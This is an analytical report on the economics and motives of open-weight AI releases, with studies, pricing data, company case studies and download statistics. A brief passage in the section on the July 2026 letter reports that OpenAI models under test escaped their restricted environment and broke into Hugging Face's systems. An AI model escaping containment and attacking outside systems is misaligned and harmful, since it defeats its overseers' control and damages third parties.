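*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) argues that a company gains less from opening a model the closer the model is to the best available. A company that publishes a model can build outsiders' free improvements into its own products, while one that keeps its model closed can sell access to it straight away. Customers pay more for access to a model that is far ahead of the free ones, so its owner has more to lose by opening it, as in the worked example.

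Habibi studied 86 models that had scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge marked out of 100. A ten-point lead over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. This link may look stronger than it is because weak closed models seldom have published scores.

Habibi measured a model's lead over the best open model, not its distance from the best model of any kind. A closed model can trail the world's best and still be far ahead of any free one. After Habibi controlled for this lead, a model's own score made no difference to whether its developer published it. Jamison and Yu used distance from the overall frontier and included a separate penalty for opening a model close to it, which they estimated at about zero. They think the falling effect of openness on adoption had already captured this penalty. But they attribute that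 fall to hardware, not lost sales, so Habibi's data on 86 models remain the better evidence for the argument.

Company size also matters. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to open a model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other companies. Habibi argues that a company with few products gains little from outside improvements, while one that owned nearly every use of the technology could make the improvements itself, so companies in between have the most reason to open their models. Patent records suggest that even the largest companies are in between. IBM filed the most patent applications on generating text, but they fell into only a quarter of the technical categories involved.

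Openness is profitable in the long run only if a release leads outsiders to do more work. Habibi looked for this effect in Meta's release of its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, under a licence that barred commercial use. Habibi compared weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, between about 6,400 people who had contributed to research on language models and about 4,800 who worked on projects outside AI. Activity among the language-model researchers rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the others, depending on the method. Their public code changes also rose, but the increase was clear only among academics.

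The rise is hard to attribute to LLaMA because ChatGPT had appeared three months earlier, GPT-4 followed in March, and Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA. When the count stopped the day before GPT-4 came out, the rise was smaller but still clear. The result is reasonable evidence that an open release can stimulate academic work, but it can't show that Meta gained anything from that work.

### What the profit estimates rest on

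The adoption estimates assume that companies decide how open a model will be before they know how popular it will become. The estimates could be wrong if, for example, a company loosened a model's terms because it was doing badly, or documented it better because it was doing well. Jamison and Yu argue that training and safety work take months and that nobody can recall published weights. This is convincing for the weights, but every model in the data has the same score for those, so the differences in openness come from other features, such as licences, documentation and software support. Companies can revise licences and documentation after release, and developers of common software have the most reason to support popular models. Jamison and Yu checked the documentation in February 2026, more than two years after some of the models came out, so popularity may have raised some of the scores.

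The 475 observations also cover only 95 models, each appearing about five times. A model's openness score never changes, so the comparison is effectively between those 95 models. The margins of error account for shocks shared within a month but not for repeated observations of the same model, so they are probably too narrow.

The spillover estimate is based on only 62 pairs from a handful of owners, and it is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. It also does not control for time. Models everywhere improved quickly over these two years while more people were building on them, so both numbers could have risen together even if companies learned nothing from outsiders.

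The number of derivatives is a poor stand-in for revenue. It rises when someone fine-tunes a model on a university computer, which earns the owner nothing, but not when a business sends the unaltered model millions of requests through the owner's paid service. The method can rank models by how much people modify them, but its "units" of profit can't be converted into dollars.

The split between short-run and long-run gains depends on the two-step method. Jamison and Yu begin by assuming that an adopter is worth 2.5 units and end with an estimate of 0.03. They tried feeding that estimate back into the first step until the assumed and estimated values agreed, but the calculation was unstable. As a check, they began with 5 instead. This doubled the estimated cost and both gains, which necessarily left the balance between the gains unchanged, so the check is weak support for the split. The two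 gains are also hard to separate because the equations define the long-run gain as the short-run gain multiplied by the successor's quality and some constants.

The method also assumes that companies make good decisions about openness. If Meta opened its models more than was good for it, the equations would count the mistake as long-run value.

The data cover only downloadable models, so fully closed models are missing and OpenAI appears only through the weights it has published. Comparing these models can suggest what a company gains from a freer licence or better documentation, but it can't show what the company would have earned by keeping the weights private, which is the choice that decides whether researchers get a model at all.

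### What users pay for open and closed models

Prices and usage show more directly what a company gives up by releasing a model openly. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models through one API. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 per cent of the tokens and brought in about 96 per cent of the revenue. In the summer, users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which is 87 per cent less.

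The open models were close behind in ability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they reached about 90 per cent of the closed models' scores. An open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed one in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Competition between hosts explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on the marketplace, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Low prices help users but leave little for the developer. In one September week, users spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and about $76,000 on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's total was the highest for any developer of open models, and part of it went to other hosts.

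Nagle and Yue also estimated how much users could have saved by switching to open models. Wherever a closed model cost more and scored lower than some open model, they assumed that all of its use moved to the open one. Spending on the marketplace would then have fallen by about 71 per cent. Applying that percentage to an outside estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. This total is very rough, because the marketplace handled only about half a per cent of the whole market.

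Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* notes that the saving also leaves out the cost of switching. Public tests may also miss what users were paying for. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the leading closed models' biggest gains over open ones feel "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". Nagle and Yue accept that users may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, and treat the $24.8 billion as the value of whatever kept them there. Users could also have had some of the saving without open models, because newer and cheaper closed models beat many of the old ones too. If open models had disappeared, their users would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more.

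Nagle is the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which would benefit if more businesses chose open models. In a summary written for the foundation, Nagle used the findings to argue that it should help educate the market. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) reports that the foundation's research arm had earlier carried out a study for Meta. These ties are a reason to treat the headline saving with care, though they don't make the prices wrong.

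Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) separately found much the same pattern in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud. Open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with equal test scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30 per cent. The team also found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models took users mainly from older Sonnet models and hardly affected other companies, which suggests that customers valued something in them that test scores did not capture. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to both open and closed models.

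### The change in 2026

*State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on the same marketplace rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in late November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, so an open-weight token cost users, on average, roughly a tenth as much as a closed one. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar shift on a marketplace run by the software company Vercel, where open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens in August.

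OpenRouter gives two main reasons. Open-weight models became good enough to work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and call the model at each one. Agents also use far more text, so small differences in price add up quickly. In October 2026 an average agent request carried about 86,200 tokens, against 3,500 for a person's. The marketplace's average token price fell by 84 per cent between January and November, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, attributes 28 per cent of that fall to users moving to cheaper open-weight models.

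The worked example's assumption that opening a model quadruples its users looked doubtful on the 2025 evidence, but the 2026 figures make it more believable. Open-weight models' share of spending also rose, from about 4 per cent in mid-2025 to about a quarter. However, marketplace users are unusually willing to switch models, and they pay whichever host they choose, which may not be the developer.

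Jamison and Yu's data end before this shift, and their measure would have missed most of it, because an agent that calls a hosted model creates no derivative. The companies involved have changed too. 凤凰网科技 reports that seven of the ten most used developers of open-weight models on the marketplace are Chinese, and that those seven account for 83 per cent of the tokens used on such models there. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that Chinese industrial policy probably plays a part in these releases and that outsiders may never be able to tell how much state support the companies receive. If a government subsidises some of the releases, Jamison and Yu's method would count the subsidy as long-run value to the company.

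## What five companies did and how they explained it

Economists can estimate roughly how much a company earns from openness, but those estimates don't show why it chose to be open. Company records are more direct evidence of its reasons. Releases, licences and prices show what the company did, and it often gave something up to do it. Letters, blog posts and interviews show what executives wanted customers, investors or lawmakers to believe. An executive's stated reason deserves more weight if the company keeps acting on it after its circumstances change.

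Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba are useful to compare because they make money in different ways. Five cases can show that a motive influenced some releases, but not how common that motive is.

### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has changed course twice since it first released a language model. The table lists its main models.

| Date | Model | Who can download the weights | Terms |
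|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Meta's own licence, with a limit for very large companies |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Much the same |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Much the same |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
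| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepts the licence | Meta's new Muse Model License |
| Autumn 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody | Closed |

Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported that Meta offered Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The licence's restrictions were aimed mainly at Meta's largest rivals. IntuitionLabs notes that the Llama 4 licence's limit of 700 million monthly users applies on the day Meta releases the version, so a start-up that passes the limit later can keep using that version. The Llama 4 terms also excluded people and companies based in the European Union, including university researchers.

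Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why releasing AI models openly suited the company in a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Apple's rules for the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*, he also wrote that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because selling AI was not its business. He expected outsiders to improve the software around Llama, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as wanting open-source AI to become the industry standard. Earlier in 2024 he had told investors that openness helped Meta recruit researchers, who like to work on widely used systems.

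Some of these reasons have become less convincing, and the one about revenue was never quite right. A filing in a copyright lawsuit, made public in March 2025, showed that Meta took a share of the revenue of companies that hosted Llama. By the summer of 2026, Meta was also selling access directly. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Muse Spark 1.1 as the first model on Meta's new paid API, at a fraction of what the nearest rivals charged for output. Once a company sells access to a model, releasing the weights for free creates competition for that product.

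Recruitment also looks doubtful as an explanation for openness. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta spent $14.3 billion in June 2025 on 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its own chief AI officer, and offered some recruits pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting team produced a closed model. Openness may still attract researchers, but Meta evidently found that it could also attract them with money.

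In July 2025, Zuckerberg had signalled that Meta might close some models, writing that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of very capable AI. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6 per cent. Investors may have liked the model itself, so the rise is weak evidence that they wanted it closed. Meta already planned to release some version of it under an open-source licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Developers who had built on Llama kept their copies, but the next model in Meta's main line that they could download, Muse Glimmer, came sixteen months after Llama 4.

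Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, on 10 August 2026. Meta made it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). The free model was therefore a by-product of the closed one. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

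On the same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He argues that no single AI could serve everyone's conflicting values, so the safest course is to spread the technology widely and let people and institutions check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. But he promises only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

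Zuckerberg also uses the essay to ask the American government for fewer restrictions on training data, so that American open models can compete with Chinese ones. He wants companies to remain free to use distillation, opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and warns against any policy that delays American releases by even a month. Looser rules on data and distillation would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter and pays for the computing the essay describes.

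On 15 October, about ten weeks after the closed launch of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta released the model's weights as Muse Spark Open, as it had promised. In the summer, Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* had described the Muse Spark models as unlikely to become open-weight soon, because frontier models cost too much to give away. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the released model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. If each parameter takes up about one byte, the model fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so a well-funded university group could run it in an office.

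Meta's announcement lists weights and tools for running and fine-tuning them, but no training data. The Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask permission. Under the G7's labels, the release would probably count as "Weights Available", like Llama, while Muse Glimmer qualifies as "Open Weights". Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, so it may not behave exactly like the model on the paid API.

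Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson also connects the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork. That motive is more plausible for Muse Glimmer, since a licence with commercial limits is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, and very capable models lose it anyway.

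Meta's record best supports two of the possible motives, politics and weakening its rivals. Meta returned to openness while officials in Washington were debating restrictions on open models, and Zuckerberg tied the return to specific requests. He had also presented Meta's low API prices as an attack on competitors, whose prices he called "very extreme", and free weights also put pressure on those competitors' margins. Meta's behavior is close to what Azoulay and colleagues expected of a "rogue" giant with another source of income.

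The simple complement argument fits Meta less well, because it has no public cloud to sell. At launch, seven other companies hosted Muse Spark Open. But Meta does sell a coding tool, Muse Code, and access to its own models, and a developer who starts with the free weights may later buy either.

Meta also wants feedback from users. People who run the weights at home send it nothing, but it gets feedback through its paid service. Vercel, which resells access to the model, lists a cheaper tier called Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor that runs the same weights. In exchange for the discount, Meta may train on whatever users send and receive.

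### Amazon

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a large model for programming and office work. This was surprising after Matt Garman's remark in 2025 about not giving away a model that had cost billions. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Amazon's cloud already offered more than 100 open-weight models from other developers, but Ergo was the first that Amazon had built from scratch. The licence lets people run, fine-tune, redistribute and build products on it for free if they follow an acceptable-use policy.

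Amazon sells Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for hosting AI models, for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Anyone may host Ergo, and in the worked example rival hosts could make opening a model unprofitable. Amazon competes with them by running Ergo on chips it designed. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 and about 2,200 when Amazon pairs that chip with a new one, Trainium3SR. Speed matters most to customers who run agents.

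Other hosts can copy the weights but not the chips, so Amazon has a reason to expect a large share of the hosting business. This advantage helps Amazon's cloud more than it helps Ergo, since the company plans to adapt other models to the same hardware. The faster mode is still a limited preview without a published price (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

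Amazon says customers asked for it. Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI models and chips, said they wanted a competitive open model "from a partner they trust", and mentioned worries about security, regulation and continuity of supply. This fits the complement argument, since such customers are likely to buy Amazon's hosting too. Amazon (2026) also tested Ergo on tasks from its businesses, from retail to chip design. If it intended to use the model internally, hosting sales didn't have to cover the full cost of training.

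Amazon still keeps its earlier Nova family, which dates from 2024, closed, and it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose closed Claude models it sells on the same cloud. Amazon can charge for running whichever model a customer prefers. Its record therefore supports the complement motive most clearly of the five, although it released Ergo only this week and has published no figures on what it earns from the model.

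### Nvidia

Nvidia makes the chips that developers use to train and run most large models. It also publishes its own language models, called Nemotron. In June 2024 it released Nemotron-4 340B, mainly to generate artificial training text for other models. In 2025 it published modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and that December it announced Nemotron 3 in three sizes: Nano, Super and Ultra.

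Nvidia publishes more of its work than the other four companies. With Nemotron 3 Nano, it committed to releasing the weights, the training software and all the training data it had the right to redistribute. Its datasets contain trillions of tokens, and other developers use them to train models that compete with Nemotron.

A company that sells access to models would help its rivals by releasing them openly. Nvidia loses little, because those rivals usually need its chips. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, every additional model that creates demand for chips benefits Nvidia. Nemotron also steers that demand toward Nvidia's recent chips. Nvidia trained the two larger Nemotron 3 models in a compact number format that these chips were designed to handle, so developers who adopt its methods have a reason to buy them. Nvidia also sells subscriptions to business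 software that packages ready-to-run models.

The earlier conclusion, that companies have little reason to publish the data and training details some scientists need, holds for companies that earn money from models or from hosting them. But a chip seller like Nvidia gains when more people train their own models, and they need data and training code as well as weights to do that. Researchers benefit as long as Nvidia's chips remain the usual choice.

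Nvidia also has a political motive. It wants American rules to leave it as many customers as possible, and a thriving open-model industry provides them. Nvidia helped lead the July 2026 letter, and the following Monday it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities" in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI

OpenAI relies on revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions and paid access to closed models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a public question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority.

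In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It reported that the larger one roughly matched o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new flagship, as a closed model. OpenAI did not release the training data for gpt-oss or the base models, the versions that exist before a model is trained to follow instructions. Researchers often want base models to study what that later training changes.

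OpenAI did not sell hosting for gpt-oss, so the direct complement argument doesn't apply. It presented the models as a supplement to its paid ones, for customers who need to keep data on their own machines, and as a way to get developers abroad to build on American technology. A business that starts with gpt-oss may later pay for a stronger model. But OpenAI had earned money for years without open weights and released gpt-oss only after DeepSeek's success, so competition and politics explain the timing better than the prospect of later sales.

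OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 suggests that its public stance on open models depends heavily on the political moment. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI had signed the letter supporting open-weight models. A company can consistently hold that some open models are dangerous and that a broad ban would be a mistake. But researchers can infer little from the signature about whether OpenAI will release a successor to gpt-oss.

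### Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. It has published the weights of its Qwen models since August 2023, usually in many sizes at once and under varying licences. In 2024 it released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but gave the 72-billion-parameter model its own licence, which requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission. In April 2025 it released all the downloadable sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0.

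Alibaba has generally kept its strongest Qwen models, named Max, for its cloud. Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, were available only through its website and paid API. The cloud also hosts the open models, so a customer can start with a free model and move to a stronger one without changing supplier. Alibaba doesn't publish full training data for either kind.

Alibaba's executives have described this arrangement fairly openly. Joe Tsai, the chairman, explained in 2025 that the company makes its money from the cloud services people need to use AI, and that free models bring in those customers. In February of that year, Alibaba had said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That plan is consistent with Tsai's explanation, as is Jamison and Yu's estimate of Qwen's short-run gain.

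The argument is weaker outside China, where many customers run Qwen on their own machines or on American clouds and Alibaba earns nothing directly from that use. Its foreign releases make more sense as an attempt to set a standard, since developers who learn Qwen's tools may choose Alibaba's paid models later.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models, and American officials reportedly considered banning businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating the letter and counts 235 signatories by early August. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed at the start, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend.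 Amazon also signed, but Alibaba did not, as one would expect with a letter calling for American leadership.

The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They wrote that open weights also keep customers from being tied to one supplier and let outsiders find flaws. They conceded that nobody can control published weights or easily trace altered versions, but argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They asked the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with abuses through narrower rules.

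None of the signatories promised to publish anything. Several, including OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed, and many others, such as Baseten and Together AI, make their money by hosting open ones. The letter is therefore good evidence that these companies opposed a ban, but not of how open they intend to be.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on 27 July. Anthropic wrote in it that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite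 "at least as likely".

His main example was biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He also noted that developers can't withdraw weights or monitor how people use them. Yet he thought a ban on American businesses would do nothing about this, because the people who might misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed three other measures:

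- stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- action against distillation on an industrial scale
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Critics suspected a commercial motive. The Next Web quotes one who thought Anthropic was reluctant because open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy". The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells closed models, and limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese developers that undercut it. But Amodei had argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The signatories' positions also matched their business interests just as closely, so a commercial motive doesn't settle which side is right.

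Both sides could cite an incident from that same month. According to Axios, OpenAI models under test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. That supports the signatories' point about defence. The incident also showed how capable AI had become at attacking real systems. Amodei wants tests before release because of such capabilities, and because published weights cannot be recalled. But one attack on software is weak evidence about the risks in biology, which worry him most.

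### Do companies open only what lags behind?

Habibi and others predict that companies publish models that trail the best and keep the leading ones closed. Amazon's launch tests of Ergo provide a rough check of this prediction for three of the five companies. The table gives scores for their open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro (the strongest Chinese rival), and whichever closed model did best.

| Test | Ergo | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
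|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public programming tasks) | 74.2 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private programming tasks) | 65.4 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 89.0 | 90.8 |

Amazon chose the tests and ran most of them itself, and it may have set up its own model more carefully than its rivals'. Still, the results suggest that how far open models trail closed ones depends on the task. The best open model scores slightly higher than the best closed one on DeepSWE, but open models are far behind on Amazon's long private tasks. They also trail on some other public programming tests, such as FrontierSWE v2, where the best open model scores 31.5 and the best closed one 69.9.

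Most of the releases fit the prediction. OpenAI published gpt-oss just before a much stronger closed model. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 but kept Muse Wonder closed, and Alibaba has generally kept its Max versions closed. DeSantis said that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models.

Other cases don't fit:

- **Llama 3.1, July 2024.** Meta published its best model, with 405 billion parameters, and described it as a match for the leading closed ones. Zuckerberg argued at the time that rivals caught up so quickly that one release gave little away.
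- **Muse Spark, April 2026.** Meta closed a model although, by its own account, it had only narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Amazon's Nova models.** Amazon kept these closed while they trailed the frontier and published weights only when it had a stronger model.
- **Ergo, measured against other open models.** Habibi found that developers are less likely to publish a model that is well ahead of the free ones. On Amazon's private tests Ergo beat every open model in the comparison, and Amazon published it anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on most of the public tests, so the lead is uncertain.

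Nvidia fits the prediction less clearly. Nemotron 3 Ultra trails badly in these tests, as predicted, but Nvidia has no stronger language model that it sells instead. Because Nvidia earns money from chips, it would have much the same reason to publish a leading model.

How far a model trails therefore predicts fairly well which models a company will release, but poorly whether it will release any. Amazon and Meta both kept trailing models closed. Amazon changed its policy when it had fast chips it could use to sell hosting, and Meta changed its policy when the US government was deciding how to treat open models.

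## Whose models are downloaded and which ones scientists use

A company's release can change research only if researchers use it. Hugging Face download counts show roughly which open-weight models people want, but not who downloads them. Papers appear months after the work and cover far fewer people, but they name the models that scientists ran, including closed ones that nobody can download.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

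*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It left out image generators and embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier.

| Developer's home region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
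|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads at the end of July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads. Six months later, Qwen had 942 million and Llama had 476 million.

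Developers who build on other people's models had started to switch earlier. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, and Qwen's began to climb the next month, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. By February 2026 Qwen's share was 69 per cent and Meta's 11 per cent. These are shares of each month's new derivatives, so they change faster than running totals of downloads, which still include everything people downloaded in 2023.

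The download totals are inexact. Lambert and Brand also report over 3 billion downloads for the same models and period, and they don't explain the difference. They removed unexplained spikes from the data up to July 2025, which may account for part of it.

Hugging Face's August 2026 review of the year so far also put Qwen far ahead, but its figures were much lower than Alibaba's. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on a Russian technology site, reports that Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for Qwen. Fortune gives Hugging Face's 2026 counts for Google and Meta as 418 million and 227 million. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's figure, quoted by Constellation Research, is 151,448, about half as many but still 2.6 times Meta's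 total. Alibaba may have included other websites, such as its own ModelScope, and it has an obvious interest in the higher count.

Hugging Face's figure for Qwen downloads is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million in February 2026, which at the same pace would come to about 1.1 billion over seven months. Either monthly downloads rose sharply after that, or Hugging Face counted models that Lambert and Brand left out, such as embedding models.

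Most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in its article on the Hugging Face review, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

### A longer record

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind between June 2020 and August 2025. The data came from Hugging Face's internal records, and several of the researchers work at the company.

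Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads, mostly of small models that classify text or images. Then Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, drew in many hobbyists who published their own adaptations. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time around DeepSeek and Qwen.

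Download rankings depend on whether a model's downloads are credited to the account that published it or to the original developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, a community account run by LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads. It had 16.4 per cent, against 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek and 4.6 per cent for Qwen. Such accounts mostly repackage other developers' models, so for some comparisons Longpre and colleagues traced each download back to the original model.

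In their data, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Although people have more open-weight models to choose from, they increasingly choose ones that outsiders can run but not rebuild, which matters to scientists who study models.

### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face's public download count measures requests for a model's files. Programs can send these requests as easily as people can, and one copy can serve any number of people. Three hypothetical cases show how much the result depends on the counting rule.

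| What happens in one year | Every request counts | One per user, model and day | Same, but only for models under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university stores a new model on a shared computer, and 40 researchers use it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test software fetches a five-year-old model 50 times a day, and nobody reads the output | 18,250 | 365 | 0 |
| A student rents a computer on 100 different days and fetches a new model each time | 100 | 100 | 100 |

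Longpre and colleagues used the two stricter rules, and the last is their main measure. They introduced the age limit because automated software keeps downloading old models long after people have stopped using them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers test their code. In a revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with none. Concentration fell and then rose again whichever rule they used.

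Download counts understate the use of large models in particular, because cloud companies and university computing centres keep their own copies, and no rule can fix this. The counts overstate the use of small models, which are convenient for automatic tests. 华尔街见闻 reports that in Hugging Face's summer review, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83 per cent of all downloads where the size was known, and models above 100 billion for 1 per cent.

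The ranking by use differs from the ranking by downloads where people pay for each token. On the marketplace OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models accounted for 31 per cent of open-model tokens in January 2026 and the phone maker Xiaomi's for 27 per cent, according to Lambert and Brand. Meta's share had fallen from 37 per cent to nothing within a year. Qwen leads in downloads because of its small models. Six of them, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, had as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers combined.

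To correct for this, Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size. The larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored below its benchmark. American companies have fallen behind in total downloads, but some of their large models are unusually popular.

### Telling use from mention

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured what scientists do with foundation models, which are large trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include language models, programs that recognise images, and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The team started with 1,629 foundation models from before 2025 and found 522,248 papers that cite at least one of them.

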